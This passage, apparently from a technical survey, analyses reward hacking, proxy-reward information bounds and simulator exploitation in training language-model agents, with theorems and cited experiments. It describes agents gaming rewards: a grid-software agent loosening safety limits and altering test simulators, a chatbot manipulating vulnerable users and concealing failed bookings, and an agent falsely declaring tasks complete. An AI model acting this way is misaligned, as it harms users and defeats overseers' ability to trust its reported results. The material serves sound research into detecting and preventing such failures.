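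1. Sort the outcomes into $L$ groups at random. The environment selects one group, and only the outcomes in that group are attainable.
2. The agent produces the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the selected group. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy needs a good top outcome in every group.
3. Without any information, the top outcome in a group is safe with probability $p_{\text{safe}}$. Raising this to $v$ takes at least $d(v\|p_{\text{safe}})$ bits about the rewards in that group.
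4. Rewards are independent, so information about one group says nothing about another, and the costs add up. KL divergence is convex, so the total is smallest when every group has the same chance of a safe top outcome. An average true reward of $\hat V$ therefore requires at least $L\,d(\hat V\|p_{\text{safe}})$ bits.

With a million groups, the designer must specify 2.3 bits for each one, although the agent will only ever face one of them. The general proof doesn't use groups. Averaged over environments, the agent can't produce any outcome more often than its attainability allows, so a high average reward requires good outcomes throughout a long stretch of the proxy's ranking.

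### The bandit case

The following derivation for the bandit case is not in the paper. Suppose there is one prompt and the outcome is the completion. The agent can write any completion with certainty, so every outcome has an attainability of 1 and the multiplier is 1. If 1% of completions are good, a proxy needs at least 2.3 bits to achieve an average true reward of 0.5.

A seven-bit message is enough to pick out a good completion from a list of 128 that the designer and the agent have agreed on. The message gives the completion's position in the list, and the proxy scores that completion highest. The list contains a good completion 72% of the time.

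If the outcome includes the prompt, the agent can produce a given prompt-completion pair only when it receives that prompt. The multiplier is then one divided by the probability of the most likely prompt.

| What the reward depends on | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| Completion to a single prompt | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| Prompt and completion, 1,000 equally common prompts | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
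| Consequences the designer cannot predict | 1 in a million (assumed) | 2.3 million bits |

In the second row, the designer still has to specify only 2.3 bits per prompt. Rare prompts can make the total number of bits large, but developers can sample prompts before training, which they can't do for the consequences of strategies that only a more capable agent would find.

The requirement grows so large because those consequences are unknown, regardless of the number of turns. If a designer knew where every policy in a long support case would lead, they could specify one safe, attainable outcome with the same few bits as in the bandit. Even a single reply could have a large multiplier if its reward depended on what the customer later did with the advice.

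The bandit also has no catastrophe in the paper's sense. When rewards are independent, a random policy and an agent optimising an unrelated reward both write arbitrary completions, so contemporary and primordial value are equal. Unless all completions are equally good, no safety threshold fits between these two values, and Theorem 1 as stated does not apply. A corollary in the paper's appendix still gives the bit counts above, but here they measure how much a designer must specify for the agent to do well rather than to avoid a catastrophe.

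Seven bits suffice only because the designer uses them optimally. Cross and colleagues study what can go wrong when training guarantees only that the proxy is accurate on most states. In their finite model, the agent can reach every state, as in a bandit with one prompt, and values lie between 0 and 1. If no state is truly worth 1, a single wrong score can cause catastrophe, because the proxy can give the worst state a 1, higher than any other state's score.

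Marklund and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. One of the four switch settings makes both trains turn and crash. A proxy can be exactly right about the other three and still score the crash highest. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a proxy could be right about all but the worst one and still score it highest. Perfect settings provide some protection. If ten settings had a true value of 1, the maximum, a catastrophic proxy would generally need at least 11 errors, ten to underrate those settings and one to overrate the worst.

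### A coding agent for a power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply their theorem to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which risks a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this strategy could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such strategies to list in advance.

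For this agent, an outcome is a record of all future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is unlikely to be attainable.

The theorem doesn't show that a designer must specify terabytes. Its KL term depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long the record is. With a threshold of 0.5, the KL term reaches a terabyte only if the baseline is about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. The baseline could conceivably be that small if almost every arrangement of the world is worthless, but the paper doesn't estimate it.

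Even when the KL term is small, the bound can exceed what a reward model can store if attainability is low enough. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 128 billion bits. At 2.3 bits per contingency, it could not meet the bound if attainability were below about one in 55 billion, no matter how much data its developers had.

### Does generalisation help?

Theorem 1 assumes that nothing learned about one outcome applies to any other. Suppose the record of an outcome includes 20 coin flips that nobody cares about. Then no policy can produce any particular record with probability above about one in a million. But records that differ only in the flips have the same true reward, so the theorem's independence assumption fails.

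Theorem 2 allows for this by grouping outcomes into known cells. True reward is the same within a cell and independent between cells, and the bound uses the attainability of cells instead of single outcomes. Grouping outcomes without regard to the coin flips would return attainability to 1 and the requirement to 2.3 bits.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation still doesn't solve the problem for the designer of the coding agent. They consider a deterministic environment in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, which they describe as an extreme version of the natural idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. A cell is then no more attainable than any single outcome in it, so the multiplier stays in the millions or billions.

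The result depends mainly on that assumption, which fails in simple cases. Suppose the outcomes in a cell differ only in how a user words a future message, which the agent doesn't influence. In a deterministic environment, exactly one wording will occur, so the cell is attainable but only one of its outcomes is. With a million equally likely wordings, Theorem 1's multiplier would be a million and Theorem 2's would be 1.

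Other cases fall in between. If a cell has 10,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the cell is attainable 1% of the time and the bound is about 230 bits. With a million outcomes per cell, the bound is under 4 bits.

Preferences may have even more structure than this. If the true reward is a weighted sum of 100 known features, and 10 bits are enough for each weight, then 1,000 bits specify it in every environment, regardless of which outcomes are attainable. The difficulty is then finding all the features, since an optimiser can sacrifice any that the designer left out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

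Theorem 2 makes the designer's task easier in one respect, by taking the right cells as given. A learned reward model has to work out which differences matter, and an agent searching for high scores will tend to find the outcomes it has misclassified. So the coding-agent argument doesn't establish that a safe reward needs billions of bits, but it does show that avoiding this would require a reward model that generalises well about which differences matter.

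The theorem also assumes that an outcome's true reward has no bearing on whether it is attainable. Developers deliberately violate this assumption when they restrict an agent's permissions. For example, a shop's software can make excessive refunds unattainable by rejecting any refund larger than the order. In the extreme case where every attainable outcome is safe, any proxy is safe and the designer need not specify anything.

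### A revised definition

No one outside the group appears to have published a reply to the theorem, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have themselves revised the definition of catastrophe it relies on. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they call it "problematic" to define catastrophe by what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because that depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

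Their new upper reference point, *baseline value*, is the average true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one, *orthogonal value*, is the average true reward of a state sequence that is independent of people's preferences and drawn from the distribution with the shortest computer program. In the building game Minecraft, such a sequence could have random blocks or empty air in place of a player's city. Performance is $\eta$-catastrophic if it falls at least a fraction $\eta$ of the way from baseline to orthogonal value. In the paper's grid example, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that earns 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

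The change does not affect the information bound under Theorem 1's assumptions. When rewards are independent draws from one distribution, any outcome chosen without regard to the true reward has the same average value, so orthogonal and primordial value are equal.

### Optimising less and asking more

The bound applies to an agent that optimises the proxy exactly. An agent that ignored the proxy could earn the contemporary value with no information at all. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' law*, shows that a small amount of optimisation can do better than this. Let $P_0$ be an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses the mixture $P$ that maximises

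$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P,\;o\sim\rho^*(\cdot\mid\pi)}\big[\hat r(o)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

This is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. For any limit on information, there is a proxy within the limit and a $\lambda$ that together give an average true reward above $V_0$. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in $P_0$ differ in true reward.

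The proof uses a proxy equal to $\eta r^*$ plus independent normal noise. A small enough $\eta$ keeps the proxy's information about the true reward below any given limit. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the average true reward initially rises at $\eta$ times the average variance in true reward among the policies in $P_0$. Suppose there are two such policies, one leading to an outcome worth 1 and the other to one worth 0, and nobody knows which is which. With $\eta=0.1$ and noise of variance 1, the proxy contains about 0.004 bits of information about the true reward. The average true reward starts at 0.5, initially rises by 0.025 per unit of $\lambda$, and never exceeds 0.53.

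Theorem 3 shows that a suitable proxy exists but gives no way to find the right $\lambda$. A real reward model's errors may depend on the true reward. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness fell from the start of training, so no amount of optimisation would have helped.

Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimisation, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from a top-scoring share of the available actions. If one disastrous setting of the railway's 20 switches wrongly gets the highest score, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of settings would choose it about once in 10,000 times.

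Developers normally stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model doesn't explicitly optimise any reward, but it might still behave as if it were pursuing an outcome, so Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when it is safe.

Marklund and colleagues also propose that agents keep learning people's preferences during deployment, through feedback on their behaviour, questions about uncertain outcomes, and evidence in the environment itself. They don't calculate the benefit, but their special case suggests it could be very large. The designer has to specify so much because the specification must cover every group of outcomes in advance, whereas an agent that knows which outcomes it can bring about needs to ask only about those. If 1% of them are safe, the agent will find a safe one after 100 yes-or-no questions on average, instead of needing at least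 2.3 million bits from the designer beforehand. This works only if people can recognise a safe outcome from the agent's description, and if the agent asks before doing anything it cannot undo.

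## Training in a simulator that is slightly wrong (a 2026 result)

The theorems so far compare two rewards in one environment. But developers can't easily train an agent on thousands of live customers, so they usually have a language model play the customer, and sometimes the tools too. The simulator's dynamics are then a second proxy, alongside the reward. Even with a perfect reward, an agent can learn behaviour that works only on simulated customers. This problem, *model exploitation*, is the main subject of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

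### A customer who never leaves

For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for solving a case and 0 otherwise. One policy asks three questions and then always solves the case if the customer is still there. Another answers immediately and is right 60% of the time. The simulated customer always stays, while a real one stays with probability 0.7 after each question.

| Policy | Return in the simulator | Return with real customers |
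|---|---|---|
| Ask three questions, then solve | 1 | $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$ |
| Answer at once | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training in the simulator favours the policy that does worse with real customers, although the reward is exactly right.

The paper's definition copies Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, with transition functions in place of rewards. The reward, the starting distribution and the discount factor stay the same. Two transition functions $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

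$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

*Trivial* and *equivalent* mean the same for transition functions as they did for rewards.

A simulator can be wrong without reversing this particular pair. Asking three questions would still be better if real customers stayed more than about 84% of the time after each question. But more policies create more chances for a reversal. If real customers stay 90% of the time, and a third policy asks one question and then succeeds 80% of the time, then asking three questions, asking one and answering at once earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the simulator, and 0.73, 0.72 and 0.6 in reality. The simulator ranks all three correctly. But an agent that asks three questions 60% of the time and otherwise answers at once earns 0.84 in the simulator, more than asking one question, and only 0.68 in reality, which is less than asking one question.

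### Why the earlier proof does not carry over

The short proof about reward hacking used a coin toss to mix the best and worst policies. The same proof works here, because the return of such a mixture is linear in the probability of heads under any dynamics. As before, the proof is enough for agents that remember the whole conversation.

The harder proof, for memoryless policies and smaller policy sets, fails because it relied on both returns being weighted sums of the same visit counts. With two transition functions, a single policy has two different sets of visit counts. Return is also linear in the reward but not in the transition function. For example, if customers stay with probability $q$ after each question, asking three questions earns $q^3$. Although 0.7 is halfway between 0.4 and 1, the return at $q = 0.7$ is 0.34, while the returns at $q = 0.4$ and $q = 1$ average 0.53. Finally,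 transition probabilities can't be negative, so a transition function has no counterpart to $-R$.

The new proof starts from the form of the value function. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under policy $\pi$, and $r_\pi$ the expected immediate reward in each state. Then

$$V = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi.$$

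Each entry of $V$ is a rational function of the action probabilities, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. For example, if an agent asks another question with probability $p$ on every turn and otherwise answers for an average reward of 0.6, its value is $0.6(1-p)/(1-\gamma q p)$.

Rational functions are rigid, in the sense that two of them that agree on a small region agree wherever both are defined. The proof uses this to compare the gradients of the two returns with respect to the action probabilities, within an open set of policies:

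1. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, then some small change raises one return and lowers the other. By the local inversion lemma from the earlier discussion of neural networks, the two transition functions are exploitable.
2. Otherwise the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. Rigidity extends this to every policy that gives all actions some probability.
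3. Any two such policies with equal return under $T$ are connected by a path along which that return stays constant. The gradients are parallel, so the return under $T'$ is constant along the path too. One return is therefore an increasing function of the other, and the two transition functions rank all policies alike.

So on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial transition functions are either equivalent or exploitable. As with reward hacking, the result covers nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies. The proof doesn't depend on why the two returns differ, so it also gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case. It assumes that every state is reachable, so strictly speaking the simulated customer needs some small chance of leaving.

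### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

The paper proves that every case of exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. In the first example, let $\pi$ be the policy of answering at once, which is truly better, and $\pi'$ the policy of asking three questions. Keep the real customers and define a mistaken reward

$$R' = F_T^{\pi'} - F_T^{\pi},$$

the difference between the two policies' visit counts. This reward gives points for asking questions and takes a point away for answering at once, so it favours the wrong policy just as the simulator did.

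The link is weaker than it sounds, because the formula doesn't include the simulator. It only produces a reward that misranks one chosen pair of policies, and such a reward exists for any two policies with different true returns. The construction doesn't turn a faulty simulator into a faulty reward with the same effects on training.

The converse is false. Suppose a conversation always lasts ten messages, and one reward gives a point for each formal message while another gives a point for each informal one. If the agent must be either always formal or always informal, the two rewards rank its two policies in opposite orders. But the customer's behaviour affects neither return, so no error in the simulator could cause exploitation.

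For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues' corrected theorem guarantees that an imperfect but unhackable proxy reward exists, but there is no such guarantee for simulators. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, one earns 0 at every step, and the third earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The third policy's return lies between the other two whatever the dynamics, so every simulator ranks the policies the same way, and none can be unhackable while giving a different ranking.

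Although this result is negative, a designer with only these three policies could use any simulator. The counterexample rules out a general theorem, but it doesn't show that exploitation is common in finite sets. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets allow an imperfect simulator to be safe.

### No exploitation in a single turn

In the contextual bandit, the discount factor is zero, so the return doesn't depend on the transition function. All simulators are therefore equivalent, and exploitation can't occur. It also can't occur when each token counts as a separate action, because the trainer knows exactly how each token changes the state.

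This depends on the reward being a fixed function of prompt and completion. If a trainer scores a single reply by how a simulated customer reacts to it, the simulator's mistakes become mistakes in the reward. Under the earlier rule that gives a point for receiving the order number, a simulated customer who always complies makes asking for it worth 1, even if only half of real customers would comply. If the agent goes wrong as a result, the failure is ordinary reward hacking. A simulator can also invent unrealistic opening prompts. The definition leaves out this error too, because it holds the starting distribution fixed.

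### How long a horizon is safe

Like hackability, exploitability does not distinguish small reversals from large ones, so the paper adds a relaxed definition. Two transition functions $T$ and $T'$ are *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, the first policy's return is more than $\varepsilon$ higher than the second's under $T$ and more than $\varepsilon$ lower under $T'$. In the first example, the return from asking is 0.4 higher in the simulator and about 0.26 lower in reality, so the pair is $\varepsilon$-exploitable for any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.26.

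The size of a reversal depends on how far a policy's return in the simulator can be from its true return. The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), limits this gap. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two next-state distributions over all states and actions, where total variation is the most that two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. The usual form of the lemma says that the gap is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with

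$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

The older proof adds a new error at every step, so the total error in probability can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states overlap, and show that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap remains after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, no return can exceed 100, and the old bound is 990 while the new one is 91.

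No tighter bound is possible. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for as long as the customer stays. If the simulated customer never leaves but real customers leave with probability $\delta$ at each step, the gap equals the bound exactly. The chance of leaving, which the simulator omits, acts like extra discounting.

Theorem 2 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this into a *safe horizon*. If two policies show a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$, the simulator's errors on the two must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error exceeds $\varepsilon$. This is impossible while the bound is at most $\varepsilon$. Solving for the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ shows that no set of policies is $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as

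$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps, which allows a discount factor of up to about 0.91. $H$ is always above 1, so the bandit is safe with any simulator.

Language-model training rarely discounts future rewards, and often gives one reward at the end. The same overlap argument covers this case, although the paper doesn't work it out. After $n$ customer replies, the simulated and real conversations overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^n$, so if the final reward is between 0 and 1, its simulated average is off by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$. In the first example, $\delta = 0.3$ and $n = 3$ give 0.657, exactly the simulator's error on the policy that asks three questions.

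| Simulator error $\delta$ | Safe horizon $H(1,\delta)$, reward at every step | Safe number of replies, single final reward, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 105 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,053 |

With a reward at every step, a horizon ten times longer needs a simulator roughly 100 times more accurate, partly because a fixed tolerance of 1 is a smaller share of a larger total reward. With a single final reward, a simulator ten times more accurate is enough for the same increase in horizon.

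The guarantee covers the worst case, and reversals in typical simulators can be much smaller. In one of the paper's small examples, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.81$, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the theorem rules out only reversals above 8.79.

I think the definition of $\delta$ is a bigger obstacle for language models. A person and a simulator will almost never give similar probabilities to the same exact wording, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to about $1+\varepsilon$. To get a useful horizon, a developer would have to group messages by what matters, such as whether the customer stays and what they reveal. Grouping is legitimate only if neither the agent nor the customer reacts to the differences within a group.

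### How closely simulated users match people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) also treat the user as the transition function in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They point out that a language model told to play a user tends to reply predictably, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures such differences. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in *τ-bench* tasks with the same agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. If the conversations were otherwise comparable, politeness alone would put $\delta$ at 0.34 or more, and $H(1, 0.34)$ is only 2.7 steps.

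The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. A prompt based on the study's findings, meant to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulator, moved some of its habits closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Exploitation requires a reversed ranking, not just an inflated success rate. Training in a simulator that overestimated every agent equally would do no harm, but the errors are uneven. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries on *τ-bench* retail tasks. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, which could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. The simulators also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and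 Indian English least accurately.

Suh and colleagues' results show a reversal, though they don't describe it in these terms. They trained assistants against different simulators, then tested each assistant with every simulator, using the same judge models to score conversations out of 100.

| Simulator used in training | Score with the basic role-playing simulator | Score with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages |
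|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-playing after a real user's opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 |

The first assistant was 0.9 points ahead with the simulator it trained on and 5.3 points behind with the more realistic one. The simulators differ in their opening messages as well as their replies, so the dynamics may not explain the whole change. With real people, the first assistant did about as well as the untrained model, so training on the basic simulator did not measurably help or hurt.

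Zeng, Lu and colleagues (*LOGIGEN*, 2026) report a similar problem in a tool-using agent, which they call "user simulator hacking". They checked it against another simulator, not against people.

### How closely simulated tools match real ones

Simulated tools are easier to check, because developers can compare them with the real ones. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the current state of a system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the new state. When the call changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 97% of the time. When it changed something, they got the whole state right only 10% to 23% of the time. Some of these errors were unavoidable, such as wrong timestamps, which depend on the clock.

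The agent often has no way to notice the simulator's mistake. On calls that required at least three state changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. For instance, a simulated refund tool could confirm a refund but leave the order marked as unpaid.

These tests covered single steps, so they don't show how errors build up. But the safe horizon depends on the simulator's worst error, even if that error affects only one call. A deterministic tool has one correct next state, so a simulator that always gets a particular call wrong has $\delta = 1$, however accurate it is on other calls.

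Developers can avoid much of this by simulating tools with code, as *τ-bench* does for its databases. They still need records of how the real tool behaves. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 real interactions, half of them failures. Simulators based only on the documentation produced generic error messages. Adding records of the tools' behaviour roughly tripled the similarity between simulated and real replies.

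A simulator's accuracy can also change during training. The 2026 survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores states that were not in the simulator's training data and the simulator's replies become less like those of any real system. Tests on ordinary conversations would miss this, whereas $\delta$ covers every state the agent could reach. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a limited number of further turns, which is consistent with the reasoning behind the safe horizon.

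Agents can still train well in an imperfect simulator. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, trained agents entirely on tool replies from a language model. According to the survey, these agents did better on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, than agents trained in the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports 50.3% for agents trained with a controlled search simulator and 45.6% for those trained with a live search engine. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that some pair of policies is misranked but doesn't show that training will end up with the worse one.

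None of these studies estimates $\delta$ for simulated users, and none trains a tool-using agent on simulated customers and then tests it with real people. That experiment would be the most direct way to find out how much model exploitation matters in customer support.

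## What training runs with conversations and tools show

The theorems establish which failures are possible, but not which ones training produces. Training runs can help with that, though it is often hard to tell what caused a failure. When an agent trained over many turns hacks its reward, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **A flawed reward.** The score is wrong about some replies, as it can be in single-turn training.
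- **A longer horizon.** The agent's earlier actions change what it faces later.
- **Access to the scoring process.** The agent can change the files, records or people that determine its score.

An experiment can separate these only if it changes one and holds the others fixed, which few of the runs below do.

### The same reward model with one reply and with several

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct comparison. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the single-turn version, the counsellor model wrote the next reply in a recorded conversation. Training ran for 200 steps, with 16 replies to each of 32 conversations per step.

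The study used MindEval as a stand-in for true reward. In this test, the counsellor talks to a simulated patient for ten turns, and a judge model rates the conversation from 1 to 6. The study also trained a story-writing model with a different reward model and evaluated it on a benchmark scored out of 100. In the table, "late" scores are averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Single-turn task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
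|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward-model scores kept rising. Much of the damage came from patterns that would be harmless if rare. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

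In the multi-turn version, the counsellor wrote up to four replies, and another language model played the patient in between. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average of these scores was the reward for the whole conversation. MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the reward-model score climbed, even though the reward model could now detect when the counsellor was repeating itself. Baldo and colleagues give these results only as curves, so there are no exact scores to compare with the table.

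Many of the exploits were also the same in both versions. The counsellor learned to ask several questions at once, offer a menu of possible answers, restate at length what the patient had just said, and comment on the conversation itself. The list of exploits for the multi-turn version also includes formulaic closing questions and replies that did not follow from the patient's last message. Both lists contain only what a language model noticed in samples, so an exploit missing from one list may still have occurred in that version.

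Neither version gave the counsellor access to the scoring process, and the failure could occur without a long horizon, so a flawed reward model is enough to explain it. The comparison doesn't measure how much the longer horizon added, because other things changed too. Each training step could include up to four times as many replies, all the replies in a conversation shared one reward, and the simulated patient may have behaved unlike a real one.

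The comparison also does not test one of the earlier theoretical concerns. Averaging the scores removes the incentive to prolong a conversation, but the counsellor could still gain by steering the patient towards histories in which the reward model scores every reply highly. One could check for this by inserting the same ordinary replies into conversations from early and late in training and seeing whether they score higher in the later ones.

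### Penalties that change during training

The penalties in the table come from a method that Baldo and colleagues call Dynalize. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty to a list each time, and a second model checks every response against the list. The training reward is

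$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ is the number of active penalties that the response triggers. The method drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

In single-turn counselling, the method produced 20 penalties, each for a different habit. After training without the penalties, the final model's replies showed more than four of these habits on average, compared with fewer than two after training with them. The reward-model score late in training was only 0.08 lower with the penalties.

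In multi-turn training, the penalties kept MindEval scores high. Because they changed the reward but not the horizon, this is further evidence that the reward model was the main problem. However, the multi-turn version has its own loophole, since each penalty applies only once per conversation. A counsellor that asks too many questions in one reply can do so again in later replies without further penalty.

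The model that proposed the penalties also judged the MindEval conversations. In single-turn training, the penalties still helped when two other models judged the results, but no people rated the results.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured responses without the habits to the original set of about 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%), and the counsellor hacked it too. Most of the new habits were different, including sign-offs so short that they seemed dismissive, but asking several questions at once came back. Skalse and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect this, since correcting some of a proxy's errors still leaves an imperfect proxy.

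### Users whose feedback the model can influence

Chatbot developers can also train on ratings from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chatbot. Language models played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth.

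The study is sometimes multi-turn, but never by much:

| Setting | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | To encourage harmful habits in users who welcomed it |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with users' views, however extreme |
| Help with a booking | 2 | To hide that the booking had failed |
| Advice about a risky choice | 2 | To play down the risks |

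The first two settings are contextual bandits, and one of them produced the study's best-known result. Even when only 2% of therapy users rated harmful encouragement highly, the chatbot learned to identify those users from notes about their character. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved well with everyone else.

This kind of targeting is expected in a bandit, where making the vulnerable group smaller does not weaken the incentive to exploit it. A small group might still be hard to learn about, but training only on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations can offset that. If the vulnerable 2% produced the highest-rated conversations, they would supply about a third of the positive examples.

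In the booking setting, the tool call and its error message are already in the prompt when training begins, so the chatbot learns what to tell a user about a failed tool call rather than how to use the tool.

In the advice setting, the chatbot's first reply affects its later ratings. After that reply, the simulated user decides whether to take the risk, and a user who takes it has a good experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. To find out how much of the manipulation came from the later ratings, one would also have to train a version on the first rating alone.

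Williams and colleagues got better evidence about horizons from a follow-up experiment, in which they removed the character notes and made half of the therapy users vulnerable. When the opening messages gave few clues, the chatbot struggled to tell the two groups apart in one turn but had no trouble in two. When the openings were identical, so that only the rest of the conversation could reveal a user's type, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

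A second turn can create an incentive to manipulate. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 5, while equally many other users rate them 2 and 8. A chatbot that can't tell the groups apart gets a higher average rating from caution (6.5) than from encouragement (5.5). If the user's answer to the first reply reveals their group, the chatbot can give each group the reply it prefers and average 8.5 on the second reply. A bandit trained on recorded conversations could learn to use such an answer, but training would give it no incentive to ask the question that prompts it.

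The study provides little evidence about longer conversations. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond its level with one or two turns. Williams and colleagues think their training method was too weak for long horizons, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

The researchers also tried two safeguards. Mixing in general safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But as with the repaired reward model, the chatbot then learned another way to get a high score, by talking users out of booking at all.

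### An agent that stopped too early

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn training for an agent that uses a screen. The agent must find a given page in a simulated app by clicking icons, and it can end the task by declaring it complete. In single-turn training, it chooses the next action in a recorded sequence and can earn four points, for the right action type, location and format, and for a matching explanation. In multi-turn training, it navigates by itself and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the page and 0 otherwise.

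| Training | Success on one attempt | Success at least once in five | One attempt, seven-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying examples only | 14.3% | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 25.2% | 2.9% |

Multi-turn training helped most on long tasks, but in one version the agent learned to hack the reward by declaring tasks complete too soon. Its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The paper attributes this to a reward that depended mainly on the final turn.

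This explanation is incomplete, because an agent that stops on the wrong page should receive 0 under the reward described above. The hacked run may have scored the last action with the single-turn formula. That formula automatically gives "complete" the point for location, and gives the point for explanation if the agent says it has reached the target page. If "complete" was also the expected last action, the agent could earn all four points on any page.

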